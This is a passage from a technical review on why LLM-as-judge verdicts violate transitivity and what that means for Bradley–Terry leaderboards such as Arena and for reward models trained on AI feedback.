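The weaker judge looks several times less consistent than the stronger one when ties are included, but there is no clear difference without them. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly chooses by position, so its averages over both answer orders cluster near 50%. Xu and colleagues suggest that its remaining preferences come from other fixed biases, such as favoring longer answers. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, so a low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge is good.

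For the three close models, Xu and colleagues separated the 217 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo picked the same winner in both orders for every pair from the 588 on which at least one verdict flipped. Its verdicts were non-transitive on one of the 217 and on 67 of the 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that non-transitivity has two causes, position bias and the judge's own shifting criteria. This comparison provides little evidence for the second cause, but keeping only the instructions without flips also removes most close comparisons, where shifting criteria would matter most.

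Asking GPT-4 Turbo to write out its reasoning first raised the number of instructions without flips from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of failures from 68 to 153. The tie rule may be part of the reason. A judge that has just argued for one answer probably assigns that answer a probability close to 100%, so two opposite verdicts average to almost exactly 50% and count as a tie.

Xu and colleagues' second measure detects milder violations. For each pair, they use the product rule to predict the win rate from the other two pairs, then calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and observed rates, which is zero when they match. GPT-4 Turbo averages 0.11 to 0.14 and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 0.26. But the formula as written calculates the divergence within each display order before averaging, so a position effect alone gives a high value. Suppose a judge picks the first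 response 95% of the time, and A is always shown before B and C, and B before C. The product rule predicts from the other two pairs that A beats B 50% of the time, but the judge picks A 95% of the time.

The choice rates pooled over all instructions contained no cycles but still broke the product rule in places. GPT-4 Turbo as a contestant won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The product rule therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo wins 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. When Xu and colleagues kept only one randomly chosen query per comparison instead of averaging four, a cycle appeared among Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus. A cycle between models can therefore result from using too few queries.

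### What the 68% figure counts

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher rate of non-transitivity, 67.96%, for Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba. The judge compared seven models' answers to each question in pairs, in both display orders and at temperature zero. For each pair, the researchers drew an arrow from the loser to the winner if the two verdicts agreed, and arrows in both directions if they didn't. They then looked for groups of three or more answers in which following the arrows can lead from any answer to any other, excluding groups in which every pair was tied. The 67.96% is the share of answers in such groups, averaged over five sets of questions.

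This share can be far higher than the share of triples that form a cycle. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except that the worst one beats the best. A path of arrows then leads from any answer to any other, so the share is 100%, although only five of the 35 triples form a cycle.

The measure can reach 100% without any cycle. Suppose the seven answers have scores of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the judge adds 1.5 to whichever comes first, then picks the higher total. Its verdict flips with the order for the six pairs of neighbours, and it gets the other 15 pairs right in both orders. The two-way arrows between neighbours link all seven answers into one group. Yet this judge has one score per answer and a constant position effect, and order-averaging would recover its ranking exactly.

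Yu and colleagues argue that judges are most likely to be non-transitive when answers are almost equally good or when each has a different strength, such as rigour, vividness or richness. They didn't measure how much either cause contributed to the 67.96%.

They tested whether cleaner training data would help by training a small Qwen judge on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, first on all of them and then without the roughly 20% that contradicted an overall ordering of the answers. Filtering reduced the new judge's non-transitivity from 64.3% to 50.5%, while dropping a random 20% made little difference. The filter removes at least one verdict from every pair that flipped, so the new judge may simply have learned to flip less often. Its agreement with human labels rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. There may have been little room to improve, since human annotators agreed with each other only 65.7% of the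 time.

### Are flips on close pairs a problem?

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that researchers put too much weight on inconsistency of this kind. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts on a pair differ by the score gap. A flip is therefore unsurprising and hardly affects the ranking when the two texts have nearly equal scores, but it is strong evidence of an error when the scores are far apart. Counting all flips equally gives most of the weight to close pairs, where flips matter least.

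They support this with a simulation in which every artificial judge agrees with a human on 60% of pairs. The judge's ranking is much less accurate when the disagreements fall mostly on pairs that are far apart than when they fall on close pairs. The difference shrinks as the agreement rate rises.

They also tested six small judges on two sets of 200 texts with human ratings. One set contained extracts from school reading material, which teachers had compared for readability, and the other contained student essays graded from 1 to 6. The table shows the readability results.

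| Judge | Same winner in both orders, all pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Furthest quarter of pairs | Flips that favour the first slot | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 61% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 97% | 0.825 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 89% | 0.755 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 89% | 0.788 |
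| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 100% | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 99% | 0.830 |

Gemma 3 4B contradicted itself on 78% of pairs, yet its ranking was almost as close to the teachers' as that of GPT-5.4 nano, which contradicted itself on 22%. Across both sets of texts, consistency on the furthest pairs correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy. Overall consistency correlated at 0.56, which was not statistically significant, but a test with only 12 data points could easily miss a moderate relationship.

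This is good evidence that an overall flip rate is a poor way to choose a judge, but the flips don't fit the plain Bradley–Terry model, which treats them as random noise. Random flips would favour each slot equally often, but for most judges nearly all flips favour one slot, and the four open-weight judges ran without random sampling. A model with a position term explains this better, because in it the judge flips whenever its preference for a slot outweighs the difference between the texts. The preference also depends on the task. GPT-5.4 mini's flips favoured the first slot 97% of the time for readability and 3% for essays.

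Even on the quarter of readability pairs that were furthest apart, five of the judges contradicted themselves 3% to 10% of the time, and Gemma 3 4B did so on more than half. Brocai and Becker suspect that the judges regard some of these texts as similar even though people rate them far apart. They also concede that close pairs matter more when comparing leading models with similar performance, as at the top of a leaderboard.

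None of the six judges produced a strict cycle on either set of texts. By far the most common failure was two ties and a clear preference, which occurred in 4% to 29% of triples. The reported percentages imply that each judge had only about 225 to 243 triples, so a true cycle rate of 1% could have gone unnoticed. The results are therefore compatible with the low strict-cycle rates in Xu and colleagues' data.

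### General choices by seven open-weight models

Close pairs explain most of the failures on AlpacaEval, but they can't explain Chawla and colleagues' result, because that test of strong stochastic transitivity compares the observed violations with simulations in which close pairs are already near coin flips.

They asked seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, to choose between items in four sets of 50. Only one task, picking the funnier of two jokes, resembles judging the quality of a text. The other tasks were deciding which of two people a runaway car should hit (from the Moral Machine experiment), which of two cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each set in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt, repeating each combination several times.

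In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues repeated the test for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess violation in the table is the average shortfall from strong transitivity minus the same average in the simulations. Each range runs from the least affected language model to the most affected. The last column shows how many separate orderings their mixture model effectively used for each language model.

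| Task | Excess violation, in percentage points | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.1 to 5.8 | 1.0 to 3.5 |
| Moral Machine | 2.6 to 9.2 | 1.0 to 4.9 |
| City populations | 0.02 to 6.3 | 1.0 to 4.9 |
| Half-lives | 1.9 to 7.7 | 1.0 to 4.5 |

Every reported result was statistically significant at the 5% level in every combination of wording and order, but with this many verdicts even a trivial violation can be significant. Qwen 3.6 35B's excess of 0.02 points on city populations is too small to matter in practice, while OLMo 3 7B's excess of 9.2 points on the Moral Machine is substantial. Pooling over prompts or orders can't explain the excess, but the fixed letter labels and approximate simulations discussed earlier could still account for part of it.

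Chawla and colleagues propose that each model switches between several consistent orderings. When they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, a mixture of up to five orderings predicted the choices on those pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine.

But the mixture can't be the whole explanation. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had only one ordering, even though the transitivity test had rejected a single ordering in the same data. The mismatch was largest for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the excess violation was 7.7 points. Something other than switching between orderings, such as correlated noise or the letter labels, must be responsible there.

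When the mixture finds several orderings, they may reflect noise rather than different points of view. DeepSeek-R1 14B's mixture puts Denver third among the 50 cities in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the main one. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country. A single list of scores with unusually large noise for Denver could produce much the same choices.

Violations of strong transitivity rule out a single ordering with identical, independent noise, but not random utility in the broad sense. To rule that out too, Chawla and colleagues would need to find reliable violations of the triangle inequality, which they didn't test for.

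### Near-copies in Arena votes

Bakshi and colleagues tested whether people separate near-copies more decisively than the models' scores imply. They used 1.8 million votes that Arena's visitors cast on 129 models between April 2023 and August 2024. They chose three groups in advance: versions of one model, different-sized models from one generation, and other models from the same company. They used unrelated models for comparison.

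For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other models imply a rate of only 60.3%. The next table shows how much larger the log-odds between related models are than their score gaps predict.

| Relation | 2023–24 votes, ties dropped | 2023–24 votes, ties in the model | 2025 votes, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
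| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and a rate of 70% to 76%. When Bakshi and colleagues resampled whole families of models, the 95% interval for the multiplier between versions ran from 1.20 to 1.76. This estimate is the least certain because it rests on only 17 pairs and falls to about 1.2 when the statistical model includes ties. Related models tie more often, with ties making up 44% of votes between versions and 35% between unrelated models.

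The 2025 votes are far fewer and involve different models. They confirm that related models, taken together, depart from Bradley–Terry, but they don't confirm the size of each multiplier.

Heavy sampling at launch is an unlikely cause of the family effect, given the earlier check on unrelated models launched together. The effect remained when each model had a separate score for each week, and also when it had one for each of 20 prompt topics. Votes were more decisive between models that worded their answers more similarly. This similarity accounted for nearly all of the family effect in the 2025 data, but not in the 2024 data.

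These results rule out the assumption that each model has one score with equal, independent noise, but they don't show why near-copies are easier to separate. Voters might notice small differences more easily when everything else is the same. Alternatively, related models might appeal to the same voters or do well on the same prompts. Arena's votes can't distinguish between these explanations because each prompt usually gets only one vote.

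Correcting for the effect hardly changes the leaderboard. The corrected and original scores have a rank correlation of 0.9999, no model's score changes by more than 8 points, and no two versions or sizes of a model swap places. About 89% of votes compare unrelated models, so those votes largely determine the scores.

The correction also improves predictions only slightly. On held-out votes from the 2023–24 data, it reduced log loss by 0.00096 from about 1.05, mostly by handling ties better. Statistical models with several parameters per contestant, including one that allows cycles, reduced log loss by at most 0.0002 and did worse on pairs absent from the training data. This is evidence against large cycles among Arena's models, but weaker evidence against small departures from Bradley–Terry, which barely affect log loss. For the typical gap between related models, correcting a 10% error in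 the log-odds would reduce log loss by only about 0.0003.

Bakshi and colleagues learned the multipliers from the 2023–24 votes and applied them unchanged to the 2025 votes, but the improvement in predicted winners was too small to distinguish from zero. A developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should therefore compare the two directly. In simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Using votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes there were.

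### Adding a third answer

Bakshi and colleagues also tested whether, in a three-way choice, a near-copy takes votes mainly from the option it resembles. Their four LLM judges were GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Eight models answered 200 Arena prompts, and the judges gave 138,400 verdicts on sets of two or three answers.

The pairwise verdicts partly repeat the Arena result. In a nested logit with a position term, the log-odds between versions of one model were 1.15 to 1.49 times as large as their score gaps predict, depending on the judge. For pairs that differed in size, two judges showed the effect and two didn't. The design includes only two pairs of each kind.

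In the three-way test, a judge chose among an answer, a second answer from a related model, and a third from an outsider. Bakshi and colleagues then replaced the second answer with one from an unrelated model of similar strength. Under Luce's axiom, this shouldn't change the odds of the judge choosing the outsider over the first answer. If the second answer were a perfect copy of the first and all the answers were equally good, as in the bus example, those odds would be two to one with the copy and even with the replacement, a shift of 0.69 in log-odds.

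When choices were pooled over all prompts, the average shift was 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.16. The interval excludes zero, but the shift is much smaller than a perfect copy would produce. Within single prompts, the average shift was only 0.03, and the interval included zero. GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 each had a clear shift of 0.12, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no clear shift.

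Pooling prompts can create the effect even when Luce's axiom holds on every prompt. Suppose two related models both have a strength of 4 on the same half of the prompts and 1/4 on the other half, while the outsider and the unrelated model always have a strength of 1. When both related models are on the menu, the outsider gets 39% of the choices and the first related model gets 31%. If we replace the second related model with the unrelated one, the outsider gets 31% and the first related model gets 39%, although the odds between them on each prompt haven't changed.

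In the judges' verdicts, a model's success on a prompt correlated at 0.35 with that of another version of the same model, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models. Differences between prompts therefore probably explain part of the pooled shift. The within-prompt result is the relevant one for scores that belong to single responses, and it is clear for only two of the four judges.

The nested logit doesn't fully explain the verdicts either. For three of the four judges, the nest parameters estimated from pairs predicted the three-way choices worse than Luce's axiom did.

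### How current the judges are

The flagship models used as judges in these studies were GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, and Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, both from 2025. The other recent judges were all small or inexpensive, and Bakshi and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning turned off. The AlpacaEval percentages therefore shouldn't be read as estimates for today's strongest judges.

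Newer models do not consistently have smaller violations. In Chawla and colleagues' data, Gemma 4 31B had smaller violations than the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks. From Qwen 2.5 14B to Qwen 3.6 35B, the excess fell from 3.0 to 0.02 percentage points on city populations but rose from 3.9 to 8.6 percentage points on the Moral Machine.

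## What a ranking means when no single score fits

Fitting software returns a score for every contestant whether or not the Bradley–Terry equation holds. For language models on a leaderboard, the equation is usually slightly wrong, as it is for the near-copies in Arena's votes. A ranking from such a fit still has a definite meaning, but that meaning depends on which pairs the judge compared and how often.

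### The closest scores

Suppose a judge prefers A to B at a true rate $p$, and a model predicts a rate $q$. The model's average log loss on this pair exceeds the lowest possible log loss by

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when $q=p$, and the same error costs more near 0% or 100%. Predicting 60% when the truth is 70% costs 0.022, while predicting 85% when the truth is 95% costs 0.051.

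Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that, with unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry fit finds the scores that minimise

$$\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,D\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,L(u_i-u_j)\big),$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the share of all comparisons that involve $i$ and $j$, and $L$ is the logistic function. If some set of scores reproduces every rate, the sum reaches zero and the fit recovers those scores. Otherwise the result is a compromise, and pairs with many comparisons have the most influence on it. The theorem covers reward models as well as leaderboards.

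Pukdee and colleagues checked this on artificial data. They altered the choice rates of a Bradley–Terry model so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the closest scores the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached the closest scores about as well as they did on unaltered data. But the predicted choice rates were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 on the unaltered data.

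### A ranking made from a cycle

The weights matter most when the verdicts contain a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The table shows the fitted scores when one pair supplies 80% of the comparisons and the other two supply 10% each.

| Most frequent pair | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal shares) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
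| A–B | 0.34 | −0.34 | 0 | A, C, B |
| B–C | 0 | 0.34 | −0.34 | B, A, C |
| C–A | −0.34 | 0 | 0.34 | C, B, A |

The judge's preferences are the same in every row. When most comparisons are between A and B, the fit places A well above B. C's good results against A and poor results against B then balance out, so the fit places C halfway between them.

The resulting order, A, C, B, contradicts two of the three majorities, since C usually beats A and B usually beats C. The order A, B, C would contradict only one. The result is still A, C, B, although with tiny gaps, even if A–B supplies only 34% of the comparisons and the other pairs 33% each.

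### Total wins

When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry ranking is simply the order of total wins, or equivalently of Borda counts. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, prove this without assuming that the Bradley–Terry equation is true. At the fitted scores, each model's actual wins equal its expected wins. With $n$ comparisons per pair, we can add $n/2$ to both sides, as if each model had also won half of $n$ comparisons with itself:

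$$\text{wins}_i+\frac n2=n\sum_{j}L(u_i-u_j),$$

where the sum now includes $i$. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $u_i$ for every model, so more wins always mean a higher score.

Total wins give the correct order if the rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, because the better of two models then does at least as well against every opponent. Weak stochastic transitivity isn't enough. Suppose A beats each of B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A wins 51% of its comparisons and B wins 69.5%, so the fit ranks B first, even though A beats B head to head. If C leaves the leaderboard, A moves above B without any change in the verdicts between them, which can't happen when Bradley–Terry scores fit exactly.

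The order can also depend on how we measure the fit between the scores and the data. Suppose A beats C 99% of the time, B beats C 95% of the time, and B beats A 55% of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry puts B first because B has more wins. HodgeRank, which fits log-odds by least squares, puts A first because the step from 95% to 99% is large in log-odds. The two methods agree when a single score fits exactly.

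### One baseline or a full tournament

Using a fixed baseline is an extreme case of unequal comparisons, because every comparison involves the same model. In the 70% cycle, the ranking is C, A, B when A is the baseline; A, B, C when B is; and B, C, A when C is.

In their AlpacaEval study, Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, which produced 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two rankings. Some of this instability would appear even if the judge followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, because AlpacaEval's 805 instructions are too few to reliably separate models of nearly equal strength.

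Their alternative is to have the judge compare every pair of models in a round-robin tournament, then fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. They measured how closely each ranking matched Arena's. The last column is calculated from the Kendall correlation, which depends on how many of the 190 model pairs two rankings put in opposite orders.

| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the opposite order to Arena's |
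|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0.814 | 0.632 | 35 |
| Round robin | 0.854 | 0.684 | 30 |
| Fixed baseline, length-controlled | 0.950 | 0.821 | 17 |
| Round robin, length-controlled | 0.964 | 0.863 | 13 |

The tournament corrected four or five pairs, while length control corrected 17 or 18. The tournament used ten times as many match-ups, so part of its advantage may come from more data rather than from avoiding a single baseline.

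To reduce the number of match-ups, Xu and colleagues propose a tournament modelled on the Swiss system in chess, where players face opponents with similar results. A new model's next opponent depends on its current Bradley–Terry score, and successive match-ups narrow down its place in the ranking. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 100 takes seven match-ups instead of 99.

The Swiss-style tournament matched Arena's ranking almost as well as the full round robin did. This is reassuring because the tournament compares some pairs much more often than others, so ranking by Bradley–Terry score is no longer equivalent to ranking by total wins. If these verdicts had contained large cycles, the two designs could have produced quite different rankings.

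### Uneven comparisons on Arena

Chen and colleagues point out that Arena picks which models its visitors compare and changes its sampling weights as it adds and retires models. These decisions affect the weights $c_{ij}$, so they can affect the ranking if no single score fits.

Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between the scores of paired models in 1.5 million Arena votes, so strong models tended to face strong opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Arena from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that some models appeared much more often than others. The highest daily sampling rate for a model from Google or OpenAI was 34%, about ten times the highest rate for providers such as the Allen Institute for AI. Arena had almost entirely stopped sampling 205 of 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Some of the researchers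 on the paper work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

Singh and colleagues used simulations to show how retiring a model can change a ranking. Four models had different strengths on two kinds of task, and the mix of tasks shifted halfway through 2,000 comparisons. Retiring one model at the halfway point produced a completely different order, because its old results did not reflect the new mix. In another simulation, seven models had fixed skill ratings, but many pairs never met, and the fit put four models in the wrong order. That error came from having too few links between models to estimate the scores reliably, rather than from misfit, since a single score did describe each model.

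Chiang and colleagues describe a way to correct for uneven sampling by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of sampling its pair, so that every pair counts equally. In the cycle with shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, this restores the three-way tie. However, the large weights on votes for rarely sampled pairs add noise, and weighting cannot replace votes on a pair that was never compared. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for Arena's scores that has no such weights.

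Arena's organisers sampled unevenly to collect votes where they would reduce uncertainty most. In simulations by Chiang and colleagues, this reduced the number of votes needed to estimate individual win rates to the same precision from 6,800 to 4,400. For Bradley–Terry scores, the number fell only from 17,200 to 16,400, or 5%. A leaderboard that publishes only scores therefore gains little from uneven sampling.

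### Narrow intervals around a wrong order

Confidence intervals measure how much the scores would change if we collected the same kind of data again, not how closely the best-fitting scores match the true rates.

Tang and colleagues give an example with five players whose true order is A, B, C, D, E. The win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so comparing every pair equally often would produce the right ranking, but only four of the ten pairs meet.

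| Pair | True rate for the first player | Do they meet? | Rate the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 99% | Yes | 99% |
| B–D | 70% | Yes | 70% |
| D–E | 51% | Yes | 51% |
| C–E | 99% | Yes | 99% |
| B–C | 60% | No | 2% |

The fit places C far above E because C nearly always beats E. B would also beat E 99% of the time, but the data include no comparisons between them. The fit therefore estimates B's lead over E by adding the small gap between B and D to the tiny gap between D and E. This places B only slightly above E, and so below C.

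In a simulation of 10,000 games, the 90% intervals were 0.72 to 1.17 for B's score and 4.18 to 4.68 for C's. More games would only make us more confident in the wrong order. No test of fit would detect the problem, because the four pairs form no loop.

The same thing happens in the 70% cycle. With 8,000 verdicts on A–B and 1,000 on each of the other pairs, the 95% interval for A's lead over C is roughly 0.25 to 0.43, even though C beats A 70% of the time.

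The "sandwich" intervals that Chiang and colleagues chose for Arena don't solve this problem. They remain valid when the Bradley–Terry equation is false, but only for the closest scores under the chosen weighting of pairs. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about Arena's bootstrap intervals. An interval of about two points either side of a score doesn't guarantee that the score will predict results against new opponents.

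If every pair has some votes, you can refit the scores with equal total weight on each pair and see whether the order changes. If it changes more than sampling error can explain, the ranking depends on how often each pair was compared.

### When two votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to delete to change which model ranked first. They approximated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to confirm the result.

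| Data | Who judged | Deletions that changed the leader | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena | LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| MT-Bench | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two human votes on Arena, one version of GPT-4 lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it overtook another version of GPT-4. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote moves a score in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score 19 times as much as a win raises it.

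These results reflect how close the top two models were more than they reflect misfit. Deleting a small share of well-chosen votes can erase even a statistically significant lead. Suppose A leads B by 5,100 votes to 4,900, which is two standard errors from a tie. Deleting 201 of A's votes, or 2% of the total, puts B ahead. With a million votes, a lead of two standard errors is 501,000 to 499,000, and deleting 0.2% is enough. The required share falls as the data grow, which helps explain why the much smaller MT-Bench looks more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert raters and carefully written questions also help.

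The table doesn't clearly show that LLM judges produce more fragile rankings than people do. Changing the top-ranked model took more deletions with an LLM judge than with human judges on Arena, but fewer on MT-Bench.

### The same win rates from different voters

Head-to-head win rates can also hide how users disagree. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) describe two groups of users choosing among six models, A to F. In the first group, 60% of users rank the models from A to F and 40% from F to A. In the second, users are split among ten rankings, all with A, B or C first. In both groups, each model beats every model later in the alphabet 60% of the time.

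Bradley–Terry ranks the models from A to F in both groups. If users try only the top three, everyone in the second group will find their favourite, but 40% of the first group will see only the three models they like least. No analysis of pairwise rates can distinguish the two groups, so a better-fitting model of those rates wouldn't help.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called local stability. A top-$k$ list is locally stable if, for each model outside it, at most $1/k$ of users prefer that model to every model on the list. The list A, B, C fails for the first group because 40% of users prefer F to all three, which is above the 33% limit.

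A simulation based on Arena data tested whether this matters in practice. Each simulated user belonged to one of the 20 largest prompt categories and ranked 20 models in an order close to that category's Bradley–Terry ranking. When users stayed very close to their category's ranking, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the condition for its top four and top five. With more variation among users, only the top five failed, and with the most variation, no top list failed. The simulation assumes that each user has one fixed ranking, but a real person may want one model for code and another for poetry. Errors in the category rankings would also look like disagreement between users.

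Their alternative method repeatedly adds models that appeal to users whom the current list serves badly. It satisfied the condition in every simulation, but its theoretical guarantee is much weaker. For a full ranking, the proven limit is about $64/k$ of users, which exceeds 100% for any list shorter than 64 models. The method also has to choose several comparisons for each user, whereas Arena's first 240,000 votes came from about 90,000 users, fewer than three votes each on average. This would be easier with LLM judges, since we can ask one judge about as many pairs as we like, but we would first have to decide whether judges or prompt types should take the place of users.

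### How often the order survives

One defense of Bradley–Terry rankings is that misfit rarely changes the order much. *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark for models that build interactive dashboards, ranked eight models from 3,325 verdicts by an LLM judge. Bradley–Terry, Thurstone's model with normal noise, and average win rates all gave the same order.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The data contain almost one verdict for each of the 28 pairs on each of 120 tasks, so the comparisons are nearly balanced, and Bradley–Terry and average win rates should agree whether or not a single score fits. Daynauth and colleagues also found closer agreement with balanced data. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 on a balanced data set of 11 models, but 0.91 on Arena data, where votes per model ranged from 954 to 30,416. The lower correlation doesn't show which ranking is better, because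 Bradley–Terry is supposed to differ from raw win rates when some models face stronger opponents.

Other evidence supports the reply better. When *DashArena* left out one topic at a time, no model moved more than two places. Tang and colleagues rejected the Bradley–Terry model in a statistical test on Arena votes. Yet online Elo ratings, which give each model one number, predicted new votes slightly better than ratings that give each model several (log loss of 0.6607 against 0.6611). Correcting Arena's scores for near-copies also left the ranking almost unchanged.

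For language models that are far apart, a Bradley–Terry ranking from well-connected data is probably right. There is less reason to trust the order of adjacent models near the top, where a developer may advertise a lead of a few points. Even when the order is correct, the sizes of the gaps can be wrong and give wrong predicted win rates. Most of the evidence for these rankings also comes from win rates pooled over many prompts, which can hide cycles among single responses.

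### What to report instead

A leaderboard can report each model's average win rate against a stated set of opponents, on stated prompts, with equal weight on every pair. A statement such as "wins 62% of comparisons with the other 19 models" is true or false even if no single score fits the judge's preferences. If the learned curve has flat stretches, two items can have different scores but a predicted win rate of 50% against each other, so Yamasaki recommends ranking by predicted total wins even after fitting scores. However, total wins depend on which other models are on the list. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a developer can raise a model's average win rate by entering many slightly weaker models.

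Separate rankings by type of prompt are useful when models have different strengths. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but only 53% of those asking for film recommendations. Each figure comes from 30 prompts, but the difference is too large to be chance. An overall win rate for this pair depends mainly on the test's mix of prompts. Separate rankings have wider intervals, however, because each uses fewer verdicts.

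Another option is a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others open. We could put A above B only if a chain of reliable majorities leads from A to B and none leads back. In the 70% cycle, A, B and C would share a rank, and a model that loses to all three would come below them. The majorities have to be reliable because a single chance upset can leave every model tied.

Evaluators can also publish the scores along with the part of the verdicts that the scores don't capture. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) adds a cyclic part to the Bradley–Terry model, based on the same decomposition as HodgeRank. If the cyclic part were large for a pair of models, readers would know not to rely on the gap between their scores.

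The most useful number for choosing between two models is how often one beats the other in direct comparisons on the relevant prompts. A table of all 190 pairwise win rates for 20 models is harder to read than a ranking, but it can show cycles that a ranking can't. If two models were never compared directly, the table should leave their cell empty or mark the rate as a prediction from the scores.

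## What a reward model learns from inconsistent AI feedback

Training shifts a chatbot's answers towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so mistakes in the scores change the chatbot's behaviour. People who distrust a leaderboard, by contrast, can ignore it or look up individual win rates. Mistakes in a reward model are also harder to detect than those on a leaderboard, because the model usually learns from only one or two verdicts per pair of responses.

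### From a verdict to a trained chatbot

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a complete pipeline used to train a model that summarises Reddit posts. For each post, the judge, PaLM 2 Large, compared two candidate summaries, explained which was better, and then assigned probabilities to the answers "1" and "2". Lee and colleagues repeated the query with the summaries swapped and averaged each summary's two probabilities. A summary with an average probability of 60% was labelled 0.6 instead of being recorded as a win.

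A smaller model then learned to predict these labels. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $q$ for the label and $L$ for the logistic function. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$-q\ln L\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)-(1-q)\ln L\big(r(x,B)-r(x,A)\big).$$

This is the soft Bradley–Terry likelihood with a minus sign, except that a network computes the scores.

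In the last step, reinforcement learning makes high-reward responses more likely. A chatbot's policy, $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with $y$. The usual objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the starting policy $\pi_0$. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the best policy under this objective:

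$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when it is 0.1, so with a weak penalty even small errors in the reward matter.

People preferred summaries from the model trained with this pipeline to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human preferences. Lee and colleagues also tried using a small judge's ratings from 1 to 10 directly as rewards. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from the standard pipeline with the same small judge 60% of the time. Ratings can't form a cycle, but using them directly also avoids relying on a reward model that becomes outdated as the chatbot changes, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing the Bradley–Terry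 step.

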